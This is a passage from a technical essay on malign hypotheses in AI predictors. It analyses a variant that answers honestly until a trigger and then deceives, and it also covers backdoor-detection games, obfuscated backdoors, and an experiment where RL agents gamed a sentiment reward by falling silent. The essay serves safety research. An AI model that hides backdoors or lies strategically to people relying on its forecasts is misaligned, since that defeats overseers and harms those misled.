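If the data don't contain the trigger $T$, $m$ has no accuracy penalty. It makes the same predictions as $h$ on the recorded data, so the two have equal likelihood. $m$ also needs very little extra computation, because until $T$ occurs it only has to run $h$ and check for $T$. A planner that reconsiders on every query whether to lie does incur a penalty, because it uses extra computation to deliberate throughout training.

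The argument about computing power is partly right. A neural network with limited capacity may never learn a branch that no training example uses, which would make it safer than the posterior it approximates. But this would be a lucky error in the approximation, and it would not change which hypotheses the posterior contains.

The two penalties interact. Data eliminate variants of $m$ whose triggers have already occurred, so the surviving variants have triggers that have not yet occurred, and the simplest of these take longer to describe as the record grows. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of the past month of your life with the simplest one of your second month, when almost everything was new.

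More data should therefore lengthen the description of $m$, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it lengthens extremely slowly. In any environment, as data accumulates, the description length of the simplest event that will later occur for the first time grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm. They see a practical counterpart in self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

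### Adding up the variants

The derivation shows only that the hypothesis class includes $m$. Because $m$ consists of $h$ plus something else, $h$ is always shorter and keeps the greater weight. With odds of $2^{-50}$, $m$ can move a predicted probability by less than one part in $10^{15}$, which is too small a change for any council to notice.

But with a million possible triggers and a billion possible goals, there are about $10^{15}$ variants of $m$, each with about $10^{-15}$ of the weight of $h$. Their combined weight might seem to match that of $h$.

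A standard fact about codes limits the total. A computer has to be able to tell where each description ends, so no complete description can be the beginning of another. *Kraft's inequality* then guarantees that the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all the descriptions is at most 1. If the joining code takes $c$ bits, and $L$ is the length of a description, the combined weight of all the variants of $h$ is

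$$w_h \, 2^{-c} \, \sum_T 2^{-L(T)} \, \sum_g 2^{-L(g)} \;\le\; w_h \, 2^{-c}$$

With 10 bits of joining code, the variants together have at most 1/1,024 of the weight of $h$. The same is true for every other honest hypothesis and its variants, so adding more honest hypotheses doesn't change the proportion.

A total of one in a thousand is much more worrying than one in $10^{15}$, but each variant disagrees with $h$ only after its own trigger. If only a single 20-bit trigger has just occurred, the variants that use it, across all possible goals, have at most $2^{-20} \times 2^{-10} = 2^{-30}$ of the weight of $h$, or about one in a billion. Variants with different goals might partly cancel out, but a designer shouldn't count on it. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power, so planners with very different goals might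 all want the guardrail to underestimate the same risk.

Some moments are riskier than others because their triggers have short descriptions. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) derives the Solomonoff mixture's predictions after $n$ identical observations, such as $n$ sunrises. Up to a constant factor, the probability that the pattern breaks at the next step is $2^{-K(n)}$. A typical number around a million takes between about 20 and 29 bits to describe, again up to a constant, but $2^{20}$ takes far fewer. The mixture therefore assigns a higher probability to a break on day $2^{20}$ than on an ordinary day close to it. The paper argues that this is odd but not absurd, since programmers did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. High peaks must be rare, because the probabilities of a break have a finite sum over an infinite future.

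So the variants of an honest hypothesis can't outweigh it, however many there are. This bound covers only hypotheses that someone could make by altering an honest one. It doesn't cover a strategic hypothesis that is shorter than every honest one, and Christiano argues that universes that evolve agents provide such a hypothesis. The closure derivation leaves almost no doubt that the class contains strategic hypotheses, but it gives them small weights. Christiano's argument could give them large weights, though it depends on several debatable steps.

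Hypotheses with small weights can still matter if another process searches for them. In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, that process is reinforcement learning, which searches for high reward among the policies to which the base model gives nonzero probability. The partner hypotheses ensure that these include a nearly optimal policy. An agent that adopts it diverges from the base model by at most about $\Delta$ bits. This bound covers the whole future and doesn't depend on how much data the base model has seen.

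They tested part of this idea with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, and an agent learned to play the teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral was also the base model for the teacher, and the agent could diverge from it by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability.

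The agents allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and after a few silent turns, more silence became likely under the base model. Most of the divergence therefore occurred in the first few turns. Agents allowed 10 nats did the same with moderate success. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". The base model evidently gave this simple behaviour more probability than the data warranted.

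The experiment supports the part of the theory about switching, because a network trained on human text could change to a simple and inhuman pattern for a modest one-time penalty. It provides no evidence of a planner inside the network. The pattern was silence, which is simple in itself, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether nearly optimal behaviour is simple *because* it is nearly optimal. Someone who only reads forecasts and never optimises against them has much less to fear from such small weights. A predictor can also decline to answer when its leading hypotheses disagree, and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves bounds on the probability of bad events under this approach.

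### Four ways to block the derivation

To keep $m$ out of the class, a designer has to make one of the steps impossible. The class could lack a planner, a way to re-aim a planner, branching, or a usable trigger.

Any language that can score a list of answers and return the best one already contains a planner, so removing planners would require a language too weak to search. Banning all planning would also exclude the honest hypotheses that predict people by working out what they would do. A limit on computation is a milder restriction that might allow enough search for a person's planning but not enough for a dangerous scheme.

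A ban on re-aiming amounts to the earlier rule that a hypothesis may use a planner only to predict what the corresponding agent controls. The developer's planner could then output only letters to the council. This option requires listing what everyone controls. It also requires the rest of the language to be too weak to build a second planner from scratch, because otherwise a hypothesis can ignore the approved one. By the figures above, building a replacement takes only about 200 bits if the world model is available.

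Branching is nearly impossible to remove, since human behaviour is full of it. Drivers stop if the light is red, and voters switch parties if prices rise. A designer can only restrict which conditions a branch may test, or what may happen when they are met. Scientist AI has such a restriction. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper requires every future variable to have the same causal mechanism as some past variable, because the laws of nature don't change over time.

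This requirement excludes a rule that applies only to the future, such as a separate mechanism for all floods after 2030. It doesn't exclude $m$ if the trigger is one of the mechanism's inputs, because then a single mechanism has governed floods throughout the record and its strategic branch has never been active. The data constrain only the parts of the mechanism that have been active, so the probability of the strategic branch depends on the prior.

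A malign hypothesis also needs a trigger that is absent from the data. If the data covered every condition that the class can express, any trigger would already have occurred, and the hypothesis would have mispredicted the data. Data can't cover every condition in a near-universal class, because there are always more simple events that have never happened. It could in a small class, but only if the designer also limits how conditions combine, since a trigger can be any combination missing from the data. A thousand yes-or-no conditions form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

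One trigger for deception is missing from the training data by design. A dataset can't contain the effects of a predictor that will only exist after training on it, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude causal models in which the current Predictor's published answers influence its own training data. No training record therefore satisfies the condition "somebody is relying on this predictor's answers", which is also the condition under which deception is useful to a malign agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding toy cases to the data in which a published prediction affects the outcome, and later training runs could include the recorded effects of earlier predictors. A malign hypothesis would then need a way to distinguish real use from practice, which would add some bits to its description, but probably not many, since a date might be enough.

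## Limits on computation and on hidden exceptions

The easiest of these restrictions to state is a limit on computation, under which the designer admits only hypotheses that stay within a budget of time, memory or depth. Even a generous budget excludes the simulated universes in Christiano's argument. The town council is a harder case, because the planner that picks flood forecasts may need no more computation than the one that predicts the developer's letters. If no budget separates them, the designer could admit $m$ and hope to catch it when its trigger occurs. Computer scientists have proved that this is possible for some hypothesis classes and not for others.

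### Memory, depth and time

A *finite automaton* reads its input one symbol at a time, and its only memory is a fixed number of internal states. It can't check whether a long run of a's is followed by equally many b's. An automaton with 100 states must be in the same state after two different numbers of a's between 0 and 100, and from then on it treats the two strings alike.

A fixed amount of memory can still be enough for planning. Psychologists who study planning often use a version of four-in-a-row in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4×9 grid. According to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, the game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions, which can all be numbered with 54 bits. A program that searches one line of play at a time needs to store only the current line, which is at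 most 36 moves of 6 bits each. That is 216 bits, the same as 27 typed characters. A memory limit strict enough to prevent this search would also prevent a hypothesis from storing the start of a sentence until it reached the end.

Limiting a circuit's depth limits how many steps it can perform one after another. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. In the class AC⁰, the depth stays fixed as the input grows, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates may grow polynomially, and each AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. Such circuits provably can't compute parity, which is whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. They also can't add up a long column of numbers, because the last binary digit of the total is the parity of the numbers' last binary digits.

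But AC⁰ circuits can plan several moves ahead in a game. A player can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move that wins. "There is" corresponds to an OR gate over the possible moves, and "for every" to an AND gate over the replies. Looking five moves ahead therefore takes five layers of gates, plus a few more to recognise a win. With 30 legal moves per turn, the circuit has to cover about 24 million lines of play, which requires many more gates but no extra layers. So restricting hypotheses to AC⁰ would still allow a five-move planner, even though it would rule out a model of a person adding up a long enough bill.

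Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, have a fixed number of layers, so a single pass through one is also shallow. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that transformers fall within a uniform version of the class TC⁰ if their numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. TC⁰ is AC⁰ with additional gates that detect whether most of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from the parallelism that makes training at a huge scale practical, so other architectures designed for such training will probably have similar limits.

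Any problem in this uniform class can be solved by a program whose memory grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. Some problems provably need more memory than that, including deciding who wins from an arbitrary position in the board game Hex, on boards of any size. So no such transformer can solve every Hex position in one pass. Other limits depend on conjectures. For example, a single pass probably can't track an object through an arbitrarily long series of swaps among five cups, but this depends on a separation between circuit classes that nobody has proved.

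Written reasoning removes much of the restriction. If a model writes down where the object is after each swap, the next pass only has to handle one more swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on how many steps the model can write. If the number of steps grows logarithmically with the input length, the gain is small. If it grows linearly, a slightly modified transformer can simulate any finite automaton, and if it grows polynomially, the transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

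Limiting the depth of computation for each answer is therefore a weak constraint if a hypothesis can read notes it left in earlier answers. Published forecasts could serve as notes if later inputs include them, because a hypothesis could store information in the last few decimal places with almost no loss of accuracy.

These theorems also concern what happens as inputs grow. At any fixed input size, a large enough circuit can store the answers. To exclude a particular ability at a realistic input size, a designer would have to limit the number of gates, and complexity theory has very few useful results about how many gates a task needs.

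### How far ahead people plan

A designer who wants to allow planning as deep as a human's, but no deeper, needs to know how far ahead people plan. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used four-in-a-row to show that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The game suits such studies because players have to think several moves ahead and because, as *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* notes, a cognitive model already describes people's choices well both in the laboratory and online.

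The model searches a tree of possible moves, usually extending the lines that look most promising. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* represents experts with a version whose settings were estimated from people who had played for hours. This version expands the tree 636 times per decision, which amounts to looking about five moves ahead. From an empty board, a complete search to that depth would cover $36 \times 35 \times 34 \times 33 \times 32$, or about 45 million, sequences, nearly all of which people evidently ignore.

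A limit of five moves would still be too strict. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* tested people on gem-collecting puzzles that required looking one to eight steps ahead. For each group of puzzles, the planner that best matched people's initial plans looked only as far ahead as the puzzles required, even when they required eight steps.

These numbers are estimates that depend on the model. A player with a very good sense of which positions are strong might make the same choices with less search. Outside games, it's also unclear what counts as a step. "Finish the degree, then move to Lisbon" has two steps and covers several years. People also plan with calendars, spreadsheets and colleagues, so a limit based on what they can work out in their heads would exclude much of their planning.

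### Can a limit exclude only the malign planner?

Suppose that $h$ predicts the developer's letters by comparing 50 drafts, and that working out the council's reaction to one text takes $c$ steps. Predicting a letter then takes about $50c$ steps. After its trigger, $m$ instead compares 11 forecasts (0%, 10% and so on up to 100%), which takes only about $11c$ steps. Any time limit per answer that allows $h$ therefore also allows $m$, provided it leaves room for the few extra steps needed to check for the trigger.

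The scheme also requires looking only one step ahead, because the planner publishes a number and the council reacts. Telling a useful lie to someone who trusts you is often easier than playing four-in-a-row well. A prior that penalises running time is a softer form of the same limit and has the same problem, since $m$ runs barely longer than $h$.

Unlike four-in-a-row, strategic prediction requires knowledge of how people use the predictor. A planner that had to work this out from physics, like the civilisations in Christiano's argument, would need an enormous amount of computation, and a time limit would exclude it. But the training data may contain the information. LawZero publishes its designs, and a newspaper might report that the council consults the system before it issues building permits. The information could also be written into a hypothesis, which adds bits to its description but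 almost no running time.

The designer could try to remove this information from the data and the hypotheses. An honest hypothesis would predict tomorrow's rainfall just as well without it, because the weather doesn't depend on who reads the forecast. But the information is necessary for exactly those questions where publishing an answer changes the outcome. For example, an honest hypothesis will get the probability of a bank run wrong unless it accounts for depositors reading the forecast.

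A limit strict enough to prevent all planning would stop errors from being coordinated to serve a goal, as they are when one planner produces all of them. The class would still contain harmful rules such as "answer 5% when asked about the flood plain", but these are not malign, because no planner picks the answer. There is also no reason for the prior to favour such a rule over an equally long one that answers 95%. Like any ban on planning, though, the limit would also exclude the honest hypotheses that model people's plans.

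### Why there is no general test

A designer who can't keep $m$ out with a limit could instead inspect the hypotheses and discard the malign ones, but no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

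No algorithm can determine, for every hypothesis, whether it is malign. Suppose one could. Take any program $A$ and an honest hypothesis $h$, and build a new hypothesis that predicts exactly as $h$ does while running $A$ in the background, one step per prediction. If $A$ ever halts, a planner with its own goals takes over the predictions. The new hypothesis is malign if $A$ halts and honest if it doesn't, so testing it for malignity would determine whether $A$ halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

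Rice's theorem concerns only behaviour, whereas malignity also depends on whether a planner picks the predictions and whether that planner controls the predicted event. The construction covers both conditions, because the planner picks the predictions only if $A$ halts, and its choices don't affect the river.

This doesn't rule out a cautious test. A checker could keep only the hypotheses it can prove honest and discard everything else, including many honest ones. The designer would then need a new reason to believe that a correct hypothesis remained, which is the realizability problem again.

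The argument also fails if the class doesn't include all programs. If every hypothesis has to answer within a fixed time, and its inputs have a maximum length, a tester can try all the inputs. For two finite automata with 1,000 states each, a computer can quickly check whether they ever reach a pair of states in which their answers differ, because there are only a million pairs. For a circuit with 1,000 input bits, a complete test is possible in theory, but nobody could ever finish it because there are about $10^{301}$ possible inputs.

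The council doesn't need a complete test. It only needs to know whether the answer it has just received is honest.

### A game about hidden exceptions

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this more modest kind of test. A *backdoor* is a change to a function that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. They consider functions that answer 0 or 1, such as "no flood" or "flood", and define a game between an attacker and a defender:

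1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is a random draw from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the class. It must give a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

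The defender can read the function's full description and see its outputs on random inputs. In the council's case, $f$ is the honest hypothesis $h$, $f^*$ is $m$, and the trigger is the question about the flood plain.

The trigger has to be random, or the defender may have no chance. Suppose each function in a class answers 1 at exactly one input. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, $f$ could answer 1 only at the trigger and $f^*$ only at some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function that answers 1 at one random input, along with a second, unrelated random input, and so couldn't tell the two cases apart.

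With a random trigger, the result depends on how flexible the class is. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "flood if the rainfall exceeds some cutoff" can give either label to one day, but with two days, they can't label the drier one "flood" and the wetter one "no flood", so their VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "flood if the rainfall is between two cutoffs" have a VC dimension of 2.

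If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of winning against the strongest attacker is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\Theta$ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if the exceptions are much rarer than one in $d$. It may seem odd that rarer exceptions are easier to catch, but a class with limited flexibility can't contain a very rare exception without the function being unusual in some other way.

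To check a suspicious input, the defender takes a batch of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the function's outputs, learns a new function from them, and evaluates it on the suspicious input. Each batch has at most a 20% chance of including any of the exceptions, so the new function usually reflects $f$ even if the data came from $f^*$. The defender repeats this with many batches and rejects the original function's output on the suspicious input if most of the new functions give a different one. With $d = 1{,}000$ and exceptions on one input in a billion, each batch contains 200 million examples, and the defender fails about 15 times in a million.

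If the exceptions are more common than this, the attacker can win. When the class can label $d$ inputs in every possible way, the attacker makes those inputs equally likely, labels them at random, and flips the label of the trigger, so the altered function is also a random labelling.

Christiano and colleagues also give a strategy that doesn't use learning. The defender samples functions that mostly agree with the suspicious function and checks their outputs on the input. The researchers compare this to squinting at the function, because it blurs details that only a few nearby functions share. The strategy works almost as well, with an extra logarithmic factor in the bound.

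These results are encouraging even for broad classes, because a limit on the length of hypotheses also limits the VC dimension. If every hypothesis is at most $B$ bits long, the class has fewer than $2^{B+1}$ members. Labelling $d$ inputs in every possible way takes $2^d$ functions, so the VC dimension can't exceed $B$. A class of programs up to a million bits long therefore has a VC dimension of at most a million, even if the programs include planners. For this class, a defender with unlimited computing time would miss an exception on one input in a billion only about 1.5% of the time.

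The numbers are much worse for large neural networks. Kaneko (2026) notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a network's VC dimension is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, which makes bounds of this kind loose for large language models. Suppose a network with 100 billion parameters has a VC dimension of 100 billion. Limiting failures to about 1.5% would then require exceptions rarer than one in $10^{14}$ and batches of 20 trillion examples. A system that answered a billion questions a day would reach such an exception about once every 270 years, and the council's question about the flood plain is probably more common than that.

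### Defenders with limited time

The learning method behind the general result takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a polynomial-time defender can still succeed for any class that is *efficiently PAC learnable*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a probably approximately correct rule from examples. The defender uses the same voting strategy with this faster algorithm.

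Defence can also be easier than learning. This is true of a class of functions that look completely random. Nobody can learn such a function from examples in a reasonable time. But any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find two that agree almost everywhere, which the attack requires.

Small decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf that contains the answer. If every input is equally likely, a leaf after $k$ questions receives at most a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after $k$ questions in the original tree and after $k^*$ questions in the altered tree. Every input that gives the same answers to all those questions gets the same treatment, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of inputs. That fraction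 can be at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$k + k^* \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

and at least one of the two leaves must be deep.

With $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$, one leaf is at least 30 questions down. If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf that deep, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the altered tree. The defender only needs to count the questions on the path to the leaf and reject the answer if there were 30 or more. This takes one evaluation of the tree and no learning.

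Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it is based on how the function computed its answer. A similar defence might work on $m$, whose strategic branch stays inactive until the trigger occurs. But an unprecedented event, such as a dam failing, also activates parts of an honest hypothesis for the first time, so unusual activity alone would not prove dishonesty.

An exception can also escape this kind of inspection. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, yet each of its gates receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so no gate does anything rare even when the trigger occurs. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form reveals the exception, but a defender would need a general way to find such forms.

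### Circuits that hide their exceptions

Polynomial-size circuits can compute anything a computer can compute in polynomial time on inputs of a given length. Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing against this class.

One assumption is that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The other is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. An obfuscator scrambles a program without changing what it does. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik, 2026) explains the requirement that, given scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour, nobody can tell which is which. A stronger ideal, in which the scrambled program reveals nothing beyond its outputs, has been known to be impossible since 2001.

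The attacker makes $f$ by scrambling a circuit that uses a secret key to give a random-looking answer to every input. When the trigger is known, the attacker "punctures" the key, producing a new key that works everywhere except at the trigger and reveals nothing about the right answer there. The attacker then writes the wrong answer for the trigger into the circuit and scrambles it again to get $f^*$.

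The proof that the defender fails uses a third circuit, which contains the punctured key and the right answer for the trigger. This circuit behaves exactly like $f$, so the defender can't distinguish their scrambled versions. It differs from $f^*$ only in the answer stored for the trigger, and the defender can't use the punctured key to tell whether that answer is right. The defender therefore can't distinguish $f$ from $f^*$ either.

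This is a worst-case result about circuits that compute random-looking functions, so it doesn't imply that every hypothesis can hide an exception. If an efficient learner can forecast floods from rainfall and river levels, the defender can check the suspicious forecast against the learner's, however well someone has scrambled the hypothesis. The danger is greatest for questions whose answers can't be learned from other examples, such as whether a particular piece of software has a security flaw, because people might have no way to check a powerful predictor's answers.

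A simplicity prior also works against deliberate scrambling. A scrambled program is much longer than a plain one with the same behaviour, so the plain one gets nearly all the weight. However, the shortest version of a program may still be hard to read, since heavy compression can also make code unintelligible.

### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

Several results from late 2026 make this worth checking. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. None of the results above depend on that hypothesis. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm runs in time

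$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

for $n$ variables, ignoring a polynomial factor. This is still far slower than polynomial time, so it doesn't rule out one-way functions.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. Anthropic's proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of that problem, doesn't show that they exist because it doesn't separate the ordinary complexity classes, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. The evidence for one-way functions is that many candidates have survived repeated attacks. For example, the cryptographer JP Aumasson reports in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos improved an attack on seven rounds of the AES-128 cipher but found no attack on the full ten.

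In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said these do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattice problems, which Anthropic's models had also studied. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes a new quantum attack on them that would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and three papers that support their security. One-way functions exist if at least one candidate is secure, so the assumption that they exist still looks safe.

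Obfuscation is less certain. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says it is believed to exist under well-founded assumptions, though the constructions remain far from practical. The best-known constructions rely partly on the difficulty of certain problems about elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could solve. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the systems in which they found weaknesses, so it is unclear from their announcement whether these problems are affected.

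The constructions also require that no attack runs in time $2^{n^c}$ for some positive $c$. The new 3-SAT algorithm is slower than $2^{n^c}$ for every $c$ below 1, so it doesn't contradict the requirement. The same goes for the attack on certain lattice problems in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. That attack depends on explicit hypotheses and has no practical advantage at any realistic size.

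If obfuscation turned out to be impossible, the negative result would no longer be proven, but that wouldn't give anyone a way to defend polynomial-size circuits.

### Where classes for human data fall

The table compares how much human data a class can explain with how well a defender can catch rare exceptions in it, assuming random triggers:

| Class | Human data it could explain | Can a defender catch rare exceptions? |
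|---|---|---|
| Theories with a few parameters | Choices in familiar experiments | Yes |
| Small decision trees | Simple habits and rules | Yes, very quickly if inputs are uniformly random |
| Circuits of logarithmic depth | Probably much everyday text | Unknown in polynomial time |
| Programs up to a fixed length | Nearly everything, if the limit is generous | Yes, with unlimited computing time |
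| Polynomial-size circuits | Nearly everything, including code | Not in polynomial time, under the cryptographic assumptions |

The middle row, circuits of logarithmic depth, is the most interesting one for an intermediate class. These circuits can do everything a transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal studied can do in one pass. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for them. They note that these circuits are not efficiently learnable if a problem about cube roots, closely related to RSA encryption, is hard, so a defence would probably need to use something other than learning. A defence for these circuits would also not cover transformers that can write long chains of reasoning, because those chains give transformers the power of the bottom row.

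Code, litigation and the work of AI agents seem to need the bottom row as well. A class that can explain all human data therefore probably can't have an efficient defence that works in every case. A class that only explains gambles and simple games can have one, but hardly anyone worries about malign hypotheses in such a class.

Even a positive result might not apply to malign hypotheses, because it would assume that the trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, and they point out that such an AI's trigger need not be random. The same is true of $m$, whose trigger is absent from the training data and so would never be selected by a random draw from them. Honest hypotheses also have rare exceptions. A forecast that ignores heavy rain on one particular plain may be a lie, or it may be correct because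 the plain has a new flood barrier.

Defenders do better when they know where a backdoor came from. Kaneko considers attackers who can influence training only by labelling which examples should trigger the bad behaviour. If training on these labels can teach a network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the trigger rule, even if the attacker hid a secret key in it. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

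This is encouraging for planted backdoors, but the defender needs examples of the trigger, and nobody has any for $m$ before it acts. $m$ also doesn't come from bad labels, since it is in the class before training starts. Christiano and colleagues suggest giving the defender information about how the function came about, including the training data and the whole training process. In their negative example, a defender who had the original key could detect the trigger easily. For a trained network, the closest equivalent would be a record of how each part of the network developed, though nobody has shown that this would be enough.

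## Allowing agents only in fixed templates

A designer could build a hypothesis class that cannot express $m$, the altered flood model, instead of trying to catch it. The most promising of the four ways to do this is to stop hypotheses from changing what their planners aim at. The class would still describe people as planners, but only by filling in a standard template. A fixed formula outside the hypotheses would then turn the completed templates into predictions.

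The form, or *template*, has a belief slot for what a person thinks is true, a goal slot for what the person wants, and a decision rule with limited foresight that turns the two into an action. The designer writes one decision rule for everybody. A hypothesis about the town consists of a physical model of the river and a completed form for each resident. The system predicts the developer's next letter by running the decision rule on the developer's form, and it predicts the river by running the physical model. No hypothesis can use a decision rule to produce the river forecast, so the class does not contain $m$.

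This works only if the designer also restricts the language of the physical model, which could otherwise contain a planner. The designer must also fix what each person controls. Otherwise a hypothesis could include an invisible resident who controls the river, wants the developer to get the permit, and has so far let the river follow the rainfall. That resident would fit the template and do the same harm as $m$.

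### Working backwards from actions to goals

Cognitive scientists already use classes like this to explain how people work out what others want. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) model how a goal leads to actions, then use Bayes' rule to infer which goals probably produced the observed actions.

Their decision rule makes good actions likely but not certain, as in the one-step model of play in games. If $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ for someone with goal $g$, then

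$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

The number $\beta$, like $\lambda$ in the one-step model, sets how reliably the person picks the best action. Someone who follows this rule is *noisily rational*.

Suppose a woman leaves home for either the café or the station, and both are equally likely. She can take the high street or cut through the park. Each minute of walking has a cost of 1, and $\beta = 1$:

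| Goal | Via the high street | Via the park | Probability of taking the high street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 88% |
| Station | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 27% |

She takes the high street. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{café} \mid \text{high street}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.77$$

With $\beta = 3$, the same observation would raise the probability of the café to 95%, because a more reliable walker rarely takes the longer route.

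To predict her next move, the system averages over the possible goals. Suppose that turning left at the next corner is three minutes quicker for the café and two minutes slower for the station. She then turns left with a probability of 95% if she wants the café and 12% if she wants the station, so the forecast is

$$0.77 \times 0.95 + 0.23 \times 0.12 \approx 0.76$$

This calculation includes a planner, since the decision rule compares routes. But the planner chooses only where the woman walks, which she does control. The formulas produce the 76%, and no planner selects that figure for its effect on anyone.

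### How well templates match people

Baker and colleagues tested their models on animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and 16 people rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a shorter way to goal B. If the alien walked around the wall instead, people concluded that it probably wasn't going to B. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point.

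The models differed in what the goal slot could hold. The table gives the correlation between each model's inferences and people's average ratings:

| Goal slot | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Whatever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

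The most restrictive template did worst because it could explain a detour only as noise. In the first experiment it fitted best with $\beta = 0.5$, compared with 2 for the model with changing goals. The rule based on the last move did nearly as well as the best model, since all four made similar predictions on most trials, so the high correlations are only modest evidence for planning over the whole path.

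These figures also measure how well the models match people's *judgements* about an alien whose path the experimenters drew. If people shared a mistaken theory of how others behave, a model of that theory would still score well.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a more realistic decision rule than noisy rationality, in which a person knows the best route but sometimes makes a wrong move. In the paper's model, the person looks ahead until a randomly drawn search budget runs out, follows the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. This can explain why someone uses a key on the nearest door and only later discovers that the gem is out of reach.

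In a pilot study, eight people judged the goals behind ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The bounded planner's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, and a noisily rational model's at 0.51. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the bounded planner on the moves of five people playing two puzzle games. Three-quarters of the way through a path, it ranked the player's real goal first 79% of the time in a game with three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a game with five. Both rates are well above chance, though identifying a goal from a short list is easier than predicting every move.

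Another of their tests used simulated hackers with 20 possible goals, each a set of attacks on up to ten servers. A class like this is full of malicious planners, but they can only attack the servers in the model and can't choose a forecast.

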